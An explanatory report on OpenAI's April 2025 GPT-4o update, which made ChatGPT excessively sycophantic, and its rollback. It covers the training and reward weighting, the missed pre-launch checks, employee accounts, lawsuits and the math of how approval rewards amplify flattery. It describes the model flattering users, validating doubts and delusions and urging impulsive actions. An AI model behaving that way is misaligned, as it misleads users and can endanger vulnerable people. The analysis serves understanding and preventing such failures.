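# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback and the use of user feedback in retraining

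## What happened in April 2025 and how ChatGPT's models are updated

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them excessively, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. Users complained, and within days OpenAI restored an earlier version. The company then published two accounts of the failure, attributing it partly to a new use in training of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers.

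### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), posted on 2 May, gives the fuller chronology. OpenAI began sending the update to users on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. In that day's entry in its *Model Release Notes*, a running public log, OpenAI promised better choices about when to save memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds".

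Over the next two days staff watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday 27 April they had concluded that the model was not behaving as they intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every ChatGPT conversation. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o. It took around 24 hours, which OpenAI attributed to keeping the service stable. On 29 April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, "hopefully later today". Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reproduces his post.

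The faulty version was in service for about five days, from the start of its rollout to the end of its rollback. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of OpenAI's two accounts, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, but that figure covers the whole product, not just the people who used the April version. GPT-4o itself remained in ChatGPT until OpenAI retired it on 13 February 2026.

### What an update changes

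OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes a language model as "large sets of numbers", called weights or parameters, together with code that interprets them. The code uses the weights to predict which word is likely to come next, adds a word, and repeats. Early in training, the predictions are close to random. OpenAI gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". As the model processes millions of such sentences, the training program adjusts the weights slightly each time, making "right" or "around" a more probable ending and nonsense a less probable one.

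The weights stay on OpenAI's computers. According to the US telecommunications agency NTIA, people who use a model through a website or a programming interface can send inputs and receive outputs but cannot access the weights. A ChatGPT user who suspects that the weights have changed can therefore judge only from the model's answers and OpenAI's announcements.

Predicting text on this scale, known as pre-training, produces a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Nathan Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and facts about the calendar, much like a badly scraped web page. Tülu 3, which had further training, gave Bush's name and terms of office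 in two sentences and stopped.

OpenAI repeats this further training, called post-training, for each update of this kind. It says it released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. For each one, staff test many small adjustments to the training process separately, combine them into a single new model, and evaluate that model before launch. The name "GPT-4o" therefore referred to different sets of weights over time.

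OpenAI describes two main stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Lambert stresses that imitation works word by word towards a given text, whereas reinforcement learning from human preferences works on whole answers and also teaches the model what to avoid.

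The method took its standard form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT. In that paper, the scores came from a reward model, a second model that learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Evaluators preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

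### One prompt, one training step

By 2025 OpenAI was combining several scores, which it calls reward signals. In choosing them, OpenAI says it considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its published rules, and whether users like them. The signals have different weightings, which are multipliers set by the developer and are separate from the model's weights. These weightings help determine how the resulting model behaves.

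OpenAI's accounts of the episode don't give a formula for combining the reward signals, and published methods elsewhere differ. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a paper on training models to reason safely, adds a base score to separate scores for non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness, each with its own multiplier. Equal multipliers worked best, and when the researchers made one four times as large as the other two, training became unstable and the final results were worse. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (2025) instead takes its main score from a reward model built on human preferences, then scales it up or down using signals from an AI judge and fixed rules.

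The weighted sum is easier to follow through a single step. The example prompt comes from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave. A user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating a McRib in a hotel room at 10:30 pm. The poem does not follow the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern.

Suppose the model writes two answers. Answer A only praises the image. Answer B also mentions the missing syllable pattern and suggests adding a sensory detail. Two reward signals grade each answer, one for quality (*q*) and one for how much the user is likely to approve (*u*). The total is *q* + *w* × *u*, where *w* is the weight on approval. The scores below are invented for illustration.

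| Answer | Quality *q* | Approval *u* | Total if *w* = 0.5 | Total if *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: praise only | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 2.2 |
| B: praise and criticism | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

When *w* is 0.5, answer B ranks above answer A. The training program then works out, for each of the model's weights, which small change would make the words of B more probable and the words of A less probable, and makes that change. When *w* is 2, it does the opposite, even though the answers and their separate scores are the same, because A ranks above B once *w* passes 4/3.

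A single training step hardly changes the model, but training repeats that step over a great many prompts. Because the same weights serve every conversation, a push towards bare praise of poems may also affect responses on other subjects. Lambert notes that training on preferences carries over to new subjects far better than imitation does. Developers normally want this, but it can also spread a scoring mistake. OpenAI says that in April it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, one of several changes that together made the model more sycophantic.

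### Weights, system prompt and memory

Retraining is only one way to change the answers a user sees. With each message, the model also receives text that the user did not type, including the system prompt. An engineer can rewrite this prompt in minutes and change the model's answers without any training.

In *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, the developer Simon Willison (2025) published the wording from before and after the Sunday-night change, using text another user had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt included the line "Try to match the user's vibe". The new one told the model to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee at first presented the new prompt as the fix. Willison later added an update saying the company had confirmed that the old line had not caused the problem and that the new wording was a stopgap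 during the rollback. The Sunday patch changed the system prompt but not the retrained weights.

OpenAI also edits prompts to make ordinary changes of tone. On 22 January 2026, it logged a "Personality System Prompt Update" that made a later model, GPT-5.2 Instant, more conversational. A user who notices that ChatGPT has become chattier cannot tell from that alone whether its weights have changed.

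ChatGPT's answers also vary between users because of its memory. ChatGPT could already save notes about a user. According to a dated note in OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), the company extended the feature on 10 April 2025, two weeks before the faulty update, to draw on all of a user's past conversations, at first for paying subscribers. Willison (2025), relying on an investigation by Johann Rehberger, explains in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* that ChatGPT keeps a detailed summary of earlier chats and inserts it into the context of each new one. When Willison asked for a picture of a dog in a pelican costume, ChatGPT added an unrequested sign reading "Half Moon Bay", Willison's home town. Two people could thus put the same question to the same version of GPT-4o on the same day and get noticeably different answers because of memory, even though the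 model's weights were the same for both.

ChatGPT's model weights and saved memories can affect each other. The April update changed the weights partly to adjust when GPT-4o saved memories. Memories can also affect later weights, because OpenAI reserves the right to train on what people tell ChatGPT, including saved memories, unless they opt out. It exempts business accounts.

The layers also change at different speeds. Memory changes as a user talks, and a prompt edit takes effect within hours. Changing the weights requires a new round of post-training, unless the company can restore an older set. OpenAI still had an older set in April, so it could undo the update in about a day.

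### Sycophancy and OpenAI's rule against it

In an AI model, sycophancy is a tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. For example, a user says the Earth is flat, the model corrects this, the user insists, and the model concedes that the user is right. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) defines factual sycophancy as this shift from correcting a verifiably wrong claim to accepting it. The paper distinguishes this from opinion sycophancy, in which the model gives up a neutral position and endorses the user's view as its own.

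A model could also give a wrong answer that matches the user's belief because it doesn't know the right one. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore counts only cases in which the model answers a neutral version of the question correctly. The paper also finds that agreement and direct praise are separate behaviours inside the model, so a test for one may well miss the other.

Personal advice is harder, since there is often no correct answer to check against. In one of the *Model Spec*'s examples, a user admits to cheating on a girlfriend and asks whether she will ever forgive them. OpenAI marks it as a violation to reply that she surely will if the user is truly sorry. The model has no grounds for this claim, which is a lie meant to reduce the user's anxiety. The acceptable reply is sympathetic, acknowledges that nobody can predict her reaction, and offers to talk about rebuilding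 trust.

*ELEPHANT* (2025) calls failures of this kind social sycophancy. It draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of face, the self-image that a person wants others to accept. Under its definition, a model is sycophantic when it protects the user's face too much, whether by affirming misguided conduct or by withholding a correction the user needs. In response to requests for personal advice, the models in the study used indirect language 87% of the time, compared with 20% for people. Some of that gap may be ordinary tact, so the figure alone is weak evidence of sycophancy.

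OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users, the April model had validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI's own rules already forbade sycophancy. The version of the *Model Spec* in force at the release, dated 11 April 2025, has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". OpenAI wrote that the facts in an answer to an objective question should not vary with the way the user phrases it, and that a user who wants a critique should get "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". The rule applied unless users or developers asked to override it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* had already reported the same aim in connection with the document's February revision. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) the day before the rollback that the behaviour clearly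 contradicted the company's stated approach, and found it concerning that OpenAI had trained and released such a model.

The way models are trained helps explain the contradiction. The *Model Spec* is a written standard, and no part of ChatGPT checks each answer against it before the user sees it. OpenAI conceded there that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the rules. Training incorporates a rule into the model's weights through example answers and reward signals. In reinforcement learning, agreement with the *Model Spec* was one of several considerations, weighed alongside whether users liked the answer.

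## What OpenAI and its employees said went wrong

OpenAI published two explanations of the failure within four days, and the second was more complicated. Seven months later, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Its account matches the company's on most points but differs on how plainly staff had warned about flattery. It also reports that users came back to the new version more often, a result OpenAI had left out of its posts.

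### OpenAI's two posts

On 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had adjusted GPT-4o's default personality to make it more intuitive and effective, but had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It listed thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the feedback it uses in training, but did not explain what it had changed in April. Willison called this first post "relatively thin".

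OpenAI gave a much fuller explanation in its post of 2 May. It wrote that the update had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that they may each have helped make the model sycophantic in combination. The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes "in aggregate" had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had restrained sycophancy. It added that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

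On this account, an older reward signal that had restrained sycophancy lost influence during training, while a new one pushed the model towards agreement. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data could have had both effects, because adding a signal to the total that training raises shrinks the old signal's share. It is less clear how memory or fresher data could weaken a reward signal, since neither is a score, and the company did not explain this. On memory, it said only that the feature had made sycophancy worse in some cases and that OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The Decoder reported, without that qualification, that the memory feature had made the effect stronger.

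Employees gave shorter explanations in public. Will Depue, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote on X that training on short-term feedback had accidentally steered the model towards flattery (VentureBeat, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*, 2025). Joanne Jang, then head of model behavior, told users in a question session on Reddit that nobody had intended the flattery, and that it can emerge when a team gives too much weight to short-term signals such as thumbs-up ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the OpenAI teams that investigated the cause reached a similar conclusion, that they had "weighted too heavily" the exchanges users liked.

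Saying that OpenAI overweighted thumbs-up ratings omits the other changes in the update and the role of the primary reward signal. It also omits thumbs-down ratings, which were part of the feedback signal and which OpenAI considers informative because they usually mean that something went wrong. Engineers could fix a single excessive weight by lowering it, but if several harmless-looking changes combined to cause the failure, a later update could fail the same way without using any thumbs data.

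It is also unclear from the two posts how new this use of the ratings was. On 29 April OpenAI described training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as part of its normal practice, but on 2 May it wrote that the April update had "introduced" the reward signal. Willison was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be using the ratings in this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. OpenAI's two statements could both be true if it had used the ratings earlier for other purposes, such as choosing examples for fine-tuning, and made them a separate reward signal only in April, but it did not say whether it had.

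Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's explanation, because the company did not publish the weights of the reward signals before and after the change, the number or age of the ratings, or the method for turning them into a score. Reward models normally learn from comparisons between answers, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to only one answer. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, therefore supposed that OpenAI had trained a separate model to predict which button a user would press. This would be unusual but feasible, and Lambert suspected that the resulting score was too easy to raise without improving the answers.

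OpenAI also published no results from tests that removed one change at a time from the finished model, though it may have run such tests in the days before its second post. For the three changes it named, these tests would be more informative than testing each change alone. If the flattery had disappeared without the thumbs signal but persisted without the memory change and without the fresher data, the ratings would be the most likely cause.

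### The review before launch

An update to GPT-4o passed through four kinds of check before general release. OpenAI described each of them on 2 May.

| Check | What staff examined | Result in April |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including on behavior |
| Vibe checks | How the model feels in use, in the judgment of experienced model designers | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
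| Safety evaluations | Mostly harms that a malicious user could cause, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI published no results |
| A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |

None of the four included a specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as mirroring the user and emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former technology officials of US agencies, cites two sets of sycophancy test questions that anyone can download.

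The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested whether people could get dangerous help out of the model. Sycophancy can cause harm without any such attempt, as when the model endorses a user's bad business plan. OpenAI also tested for deception and for hallucination, the confident invention of facts, but it used those tests more to track progress than to block releases. It reserves some of its most thorough checks, including attempts by outside testers to provoke bad behavior, for frontier models and risky new products. It did not say whether the April update, a revision of a model nearly a year old, received any of them.

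Memory makes a model harder to test in advance, because a test prompt without a user's chat history may not produce the response that user would see. Lambert points out that OpenAI would need to invent test users who cover the whole range of normal use, which is almost impossible.

OpenAI says its A/B tests compare thumbs ratings, among other things, and it had just trained the April model to earn better ones. The test therefore relied partly on the same signal as the training. If the model earned better ratings by flattery, the flattery would look like an improvement. OpenAI conceded that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show how the model was doing on sycophancy.

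Only the vibe checks had raised concerns, so OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of what it called "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users who had tried the model, and a week later described the decision as "the wrong call".

Lambert finds it easy to understand why OpenAI followed the numbers over its testers' judgment. Lambert estimates that a review of this kind produces hundreds of separate signals, and says AI researchers tend to trust a number over a hunch because their main skill is raising measured scores. Willison thought this decision was the biggest mistake of the episode. OpenAI had relied on users' preferences before. When it announced an earlier GPT-4o update, it told users it had found a version they "tend to prefer" and was still working out how to measure and describe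 such differences, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT to new model based on user feedback*.

OpenAI did not say who approved the April launch. In July 2025, Georgetown Law listed this among its open questions, along with what scores a model needed to pass and how the April version's scores compared with its predecessor's.

### What OpenAI promised to change

Most of the commitments in the 2 May post concern the review:

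- Staff will explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch. Hallucination, deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good.
- Spot checks and hands-on testing will count for more in the final decision.
- Sycophancy tests will become part of the launch process, and OpenAI will improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests generally.
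- OpenAI will develop better tests of whether its models follow the *Model Spec*.
- Some updates may go first to volunteers, in an opt-in "alpha" phase.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates, with an explanation of their known limitations.

OpenAI's promise about announcements addressed a separate failure. The company had not publicized the update in advance because it expected users to find it fairly subtle, and it admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. Georgetown Law asked how OpenAI had informed people who had already received sycophantic answers, perhaps on medical or personal matters, since better release notes in future would not help them.

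OpenAI was vaguer about changes to training. On 29 April it said it would refine its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It also promised more guardrails for honesty, a choice of default personalities, and ways for users to adjust ChatGPT's behavior during a conversation. OpenAI did not commit in either post to stop training on thumbs data or to limit its weight. In the Reddit session that VentureBeat reported, Jang said the company was building more detailed measures of sycophancy. She expected to rely more on training than on system prompts, which she considered too blunt for teaching a model to disagree gracefully.

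Outsiders can see only some of this. OpenAI announced the January 2026 change to GPT-5.2 Instant's tone in its public release notes, but it would not normally disclose a decision to block a launch because testers disliked the model. Georgetown Law found that, as of July 2025, OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had arranged no independent verification.

### What employees told The New York Times

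OpenAI's post starts with a finished candidate, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how it was chosen. Engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o from slightly different recipes, hoping for improvements in science, coding and less definable qualities such as intuition. They tested the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety on samples of users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

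By April 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the GPT-4o update, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important metric at OpenAI. Turley had previously worked at the consumer technology companies Dropbox and Instacart. In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley told the reporters that this was controversial at the time and that some colleagues did not see why usage mattered.

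HH still had to undergo a vibe check by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. One member told the reporters that the team had found HH off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway, and the reporters wrote that performance metrics had outweighed the vibe check.

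On Monday 28 April, while the rollback was under way, the ChatGPT teams met in San Francisco to review what had gone into HH. They found that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. They also concluded that OpenAI urgently needed tests for sycophancy, and decided to speed up the work already begun on them.

This account suggests that OpenAI may have had more options than the two it described, releasing the update or withholding it. If a handful of candidates reached the A/B tests, staff could perhaps have released another one with similar scores for intelligence and safety. Neither account gives the other candidates' results, so outsiders can't tell whether a less flattering version was available or how much daily use OpenAI would have given up by choosing it.

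The reporters also found that in March, Altman and other leaders had received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any human and was explaining the secrets of the cosmos to them. Altman forwarded the emails to some senior colleagues to investigate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said they had drawn the company's attention to a "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". OpenAI did not mention the emails in either of its posts.

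### Whether testers had identified the problem

OpenAI wrote on 2 May that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing", and that some testers had been more concerned about a change in tone and style. Employees, however, describe a Slack channel about sycophancy. It matters which account is right, because overriding vague unease is easier to excuse than overriding a warning about a specific fault that the company's own rules prohibit.

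OpenAI's sentence may mean that no tester reported sycophancy, or that nobody had asked the testers to look for it. The newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* takes it in the second sense and adds that OpenAI had told testers to focus on tone and style, an instruction that OpenAI did not mention. The accounts are compatible if nobody had asked for a check on sycophancy, because testers could have noticed the sycophancy and discussed it on Slack without recording it as a formal finding. OpenAI also acknowledged in the same post that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

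If OpenAI meant that no tester had raised sycophancy, the accounts conflict unless the team opened the channel after the launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't date the channel, but their narrative mentions it before the decision. Three people vouched for it, and the team's reported complaint about excessive validation is specific. At least some of the people responsible for ChatGPT's tone had therefore probably recognized the problem as sycophancy before the launch. If so, OpenAI's description of the model as feeling slightly off understates what they knew. No public account establishes whether the people who approved the release had seen the channel.

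Jang led Model Behavior at the time. In the Reddit session, held within hours of the rollback, she called the flattery unintentional and said "we didn't bake in enough nuance". VentureBeat did not report her saying anything about an objection by her team.

### Which version OpenAI restored

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* states, without giving a source, that OpenAI went back to a version dated 20 November 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries instead report that the company restored a version from late March 2025, known internally as GG.

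The March date is almost certainly correct. OpenAI wrote that it had returned to "the previous GPT‑4o version", which was not the November version, because the company had updated GPT-4o again in January 2025. The Times also reported that OpenAI did not want to go further back and lose the gains GG had brought in mathematics, science and coding. The newsletter's date has the format OpenAI uses for the fixed versions it offers to software developers, so the error may have come from confusing one of those with the ChatGPT model.

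GG, the version OpenAI restored at the end of April, was sycophantic too. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering and annoying, and the reporters counted GG among them. OpenAI said the restored version had "more balanced responses", which was true compared with HH.

If OpenAI first added the thumbs signal in the April update, the signal cannot have caused the earlier flattery in GG. Something in the earlier training had already moved GPT-4o toward flattery, and the April changes made it worse. OpenAI's two posts discuss only the April update.

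### What lawsuits have added

Litigation could bring out documents that OpenAI has not published, but the 2026 filings have mostly repeated or interpreted what the company had already admitted.

In June 2026 Kristie Carrier sued OpenAI over the death of her 24-year-old daughter Alice, who died by suicide in July 2025 after months of conversations with GPT-4o. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI designed its updates to be as engaging as possible, and that the April one made the model even more sycophantic. Its passage on that update cites no internal document. To illustrate GPT-4o's tone "by the end of April", it quotes an exchange from 21 April in which the model took Alice's side against her girlfriend's mother. OpenAI began rolling out the April update, HH, three days later. Unless Alice was in the A/B test, the answer came from an earlier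 version, so it is better evidence about GG than about HH.

Florida sued in the same month. Its complaint quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-4o had skewed towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous", according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. On 14 October eight more state attorneys general sued. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states present the models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI worked to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints have long passages in common, so they are in effect making the same argument.

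No testimony about the April launch appears to have become public, but there is some sworn testimony about OpenAI's decisions on another model. In May 2026, lawyers in Elon Musk's case against Altman questioned Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, who had left the company in September 2024. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Families' lawsuits against OpenAI over deaths were still before a San Francisco court at the start of December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

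### Measurement error or growth target

People who agree on the sequence of events still disagree about why OpenAI released HH. A week after the rollback began, Lambert attributed the episode to a simple error in training and evaluation, but reported that a surprising number of respected people in AI thought the company had made the model flattering on purpose and retreated only because users objected. People who train model behavior at the leading laboratories had told Lambert that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". They were busy with more immediate problems, such as making a model suitably permissive on sensitive subjects. Longer conversations also cost OpenAI money, and Lambert thought its culture was focused more on useful output than on holding people's attention. Staff may have missed the problem partly because many people at AI companies use custom prompts or special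 versions of the models, and so don't see what an average user sees.

OpenAI's published rules offer some support for this view. Two weeks before the launch, OpenAI forbade flattery in a public document, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted a flattering chatbot. But a rule is easy to write, and OpenAI had no launch test to check whether the model followed this one.

The case for a growth motive rests mainly on the Times investigation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a company under pressure to justify a $500 billion valuation, staffed partly by people from technology giants that aim to keep users on their screens, and attentive to how many people come back. They write that OpenAI "turned a dial" that increased usage and put some users at risk. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and the memo linked to his announcement set a goal of 5%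 more daily users by the end of the year. The memo is good evidence of OpenAI's priorities in October but weaker evidence about a decision made six months earlier.

Others have stated the motive more strongly than the reporting supports. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says management approved the update "to prioritize engagement metrics". Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that performance metrics had prevailed, but those metrics included users' preference for HH's answers as well as daily return. They did not report that engineers used return visits as a reward in training. Georgetown Law adds circumstantial evidence: departures from OpenAI's safety teams over the preceding year, and a Financial Times report, two weeks before the launch, that the company had substantially cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing.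 More time would not have helped much if staff had spent it on the same tests, since none of them measured sycophancy.

The two views conflict less than they seem to because they concern different people. Lambert's contacts train models. According to the Times, the decisive step was a choice among models that engineers had already trained, and the return rate counted in that choice. Suppose a team makes twenty candidates that differ slightly, by chance, in how much they flatter, and picks the one that brings most users back. If flattery brings users back, the chosen model will tend to flatter more than the average candidate, even though nobody asked for that. The engineers could then truthfully say that they had not aimed at engagement, even though the growth target influenced which model users received. Lambert also wrote six months before the reporting on HH's daily return rate. It is still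 unknown how much that result influenced the decision and whether flattery caused it. HH may have brought people back partly by doing their work better.

OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and watches whether users return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people through a month of daily use. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Frequent use is therefore a poor sign that someone is benefiting, although the finding does not show that heavy use caused the harm, since unhappy people may simply talk to a chatbot more. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction has the same problem if the company measures satisfaction by whether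 people come back, because HH would have passed that test.

Each of these sources has something at stake. OpenAI knows the most and has the strongest reason to present the failure as an accident, though its admission that it overrode its own testers is more credible because it is unflattering. Some of the employees who spoke to the Times did so with the company's approval. Others spoke anonymously, months after the event, and those from the overruled team had a reason to stress that they had been right. The Times itself is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, as Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* describes. The plaintiffs in the personal injury cases need to show more than an innocent mistake to prove their claim that OpenAI designed the product to hook people. Despite their different interests, the company and the employees agree on the central point,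 that OpenAI gave good numbers more weight than its testers' doubts.

The A/B results for all the finalists, the launch approval record and the Slack channel's contents would answer many of the remaining questions. On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena demands records on user engagement, retention and model sycophancy, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). A spokesperson told Bloomberg Law that the company was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

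## Why rewarding user approval can produce flattery

OpenAI's explanation for the April sycophancy is that a reward signal based on users' ratings helped weaken an older signal that had restrained it. Outsiders can't inspect that training run, but the standard mathematics of training shows that this could happen. It also shows that flattery can become several times as common while the older signal still has more weight than the new one.

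### What training maximizes

If developers trained a chatbot to raise its reward and did nothing else, it might drift into strange text that happened to score well. They therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The standard objective is to maximize:

expected reward − *β* × divergence from the starting model

Expected reward is the average score of the model's answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities for different answers have moved from the old model's, and is zero if they haven't changed. The number *β* sets how heavily training penalizes this movement, so a smaller *β* lets the model move further to increase its expected reward.

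This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best model gives every answer a probability proportional to:

starting probability × exp(reward / *β*)

Here exp(*x*) means 2.718… raised to the power *x*. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves the result by rewriting the objective as a constant minus *β* times the divergence from this distribution, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt matter, since adding ten points to every answer's reward changes nothing.

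With two signals, the reward is the weighted sum *w*₁ × primary signal + *w*₂ × thumbs signal. An example with invented numbers shows the effect of changing the weights. The starting model gives flattering answers 20% of the time and candid answers the other 80%, and *β* is 0.5. The primary signal gives 1 to candid answers and 0 to flattering ones, and the thumbs signal does the opposite.

| *w*₁ (primary) | *w*₂ (thumbs) | Candid answers | Flattering answers | Share that flatters |
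|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 × exp(2) = 5.91 | 0.2 × exp(0) = 0.20 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 × exp(1.2) = 2.66 | 0.2 × exp(0.8) = 0.45 | 14% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 × exp(0.8) = 1.78 | 0.2 × exp(1.2) = 0.66 | 27% |

With weightings of 0.6 and 0.4, the primary signal still dominates, and training makes the model less flattering than it was at the start. But users never used the starting model, so they compare an update with the previous release. If that release was trained with weightings of 1 and 0, flattery has more than quadrupled.

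Changes that look harmless individually can also produce much more flattery when combined. Suppose the old recipe has weightings of 1 and 0, and a team tries three changes that each cut the reward advantage of candid answers by 0.3. Each change alone raises flattery from 3.3% to 5.8%, which a review could easily miss. Together they raise it to 17%, rather than the 11% or so expected from adding the three increases, because each change multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.8. This fits OpenAI's report that its changes had looked beneficial individually.

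### When training increases agreement

The toy example assumes that one signal favors flattery. Shapira and colleagues examine when a learned reward would do the same. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, and divide answers by whether they endorse it. They define a model's sycophancy as its average probability of endorsing the false belief. They assume that training reaches the exact solution above, which real training only approximates.

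Let *p* be the starting model's probability of agreeing with the user. Training then changes that probability by:

*p* × (1 − *p*) × (*M*agree − *M*correct) / *Z*

Each *M* is the average of exp(reward / *β*) over one group of answers, and *Z* is the average over all answers. (The paper's *β* is the inverse of the *β* used here.) Agreement increases exactly when *M*agree is larger than *M*correct. With weightings of 0.4 and 0.6 in the toy example, the formula gives 0.2 × 0.8 × (3.32 − 2.23) / 2.44, or about 0.07, which is the rise from 20% to 27%.

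The factor *p* × (1 − *p*) is close to zero when the starting model almost always corrects the user. Training should therefore add little sycophancy on questions like the shape of the Earth, and more on questions where the model corrects the user only some of the time, such as whether a business plan is good.

Light training increases agreement if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Under heavy training, rare answers with very high scores matter most, which can reverse the effect. Suppose every correction scores 1, while one agreeing answer in ten scores 5 and the rest score 0. Agreeing answers average only 0.5, so light training reduces agreement, but heavy training increases it. A short trial run could therefore show agreement falling even though longer training would increase it.

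Reward models usually learn from people's comparisons of answers using the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that people prefer one to the other. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data and preferences that fit this model. Under these assumptions, agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than corrections exactly when their average log-odds of being preferred to a correction are positive.

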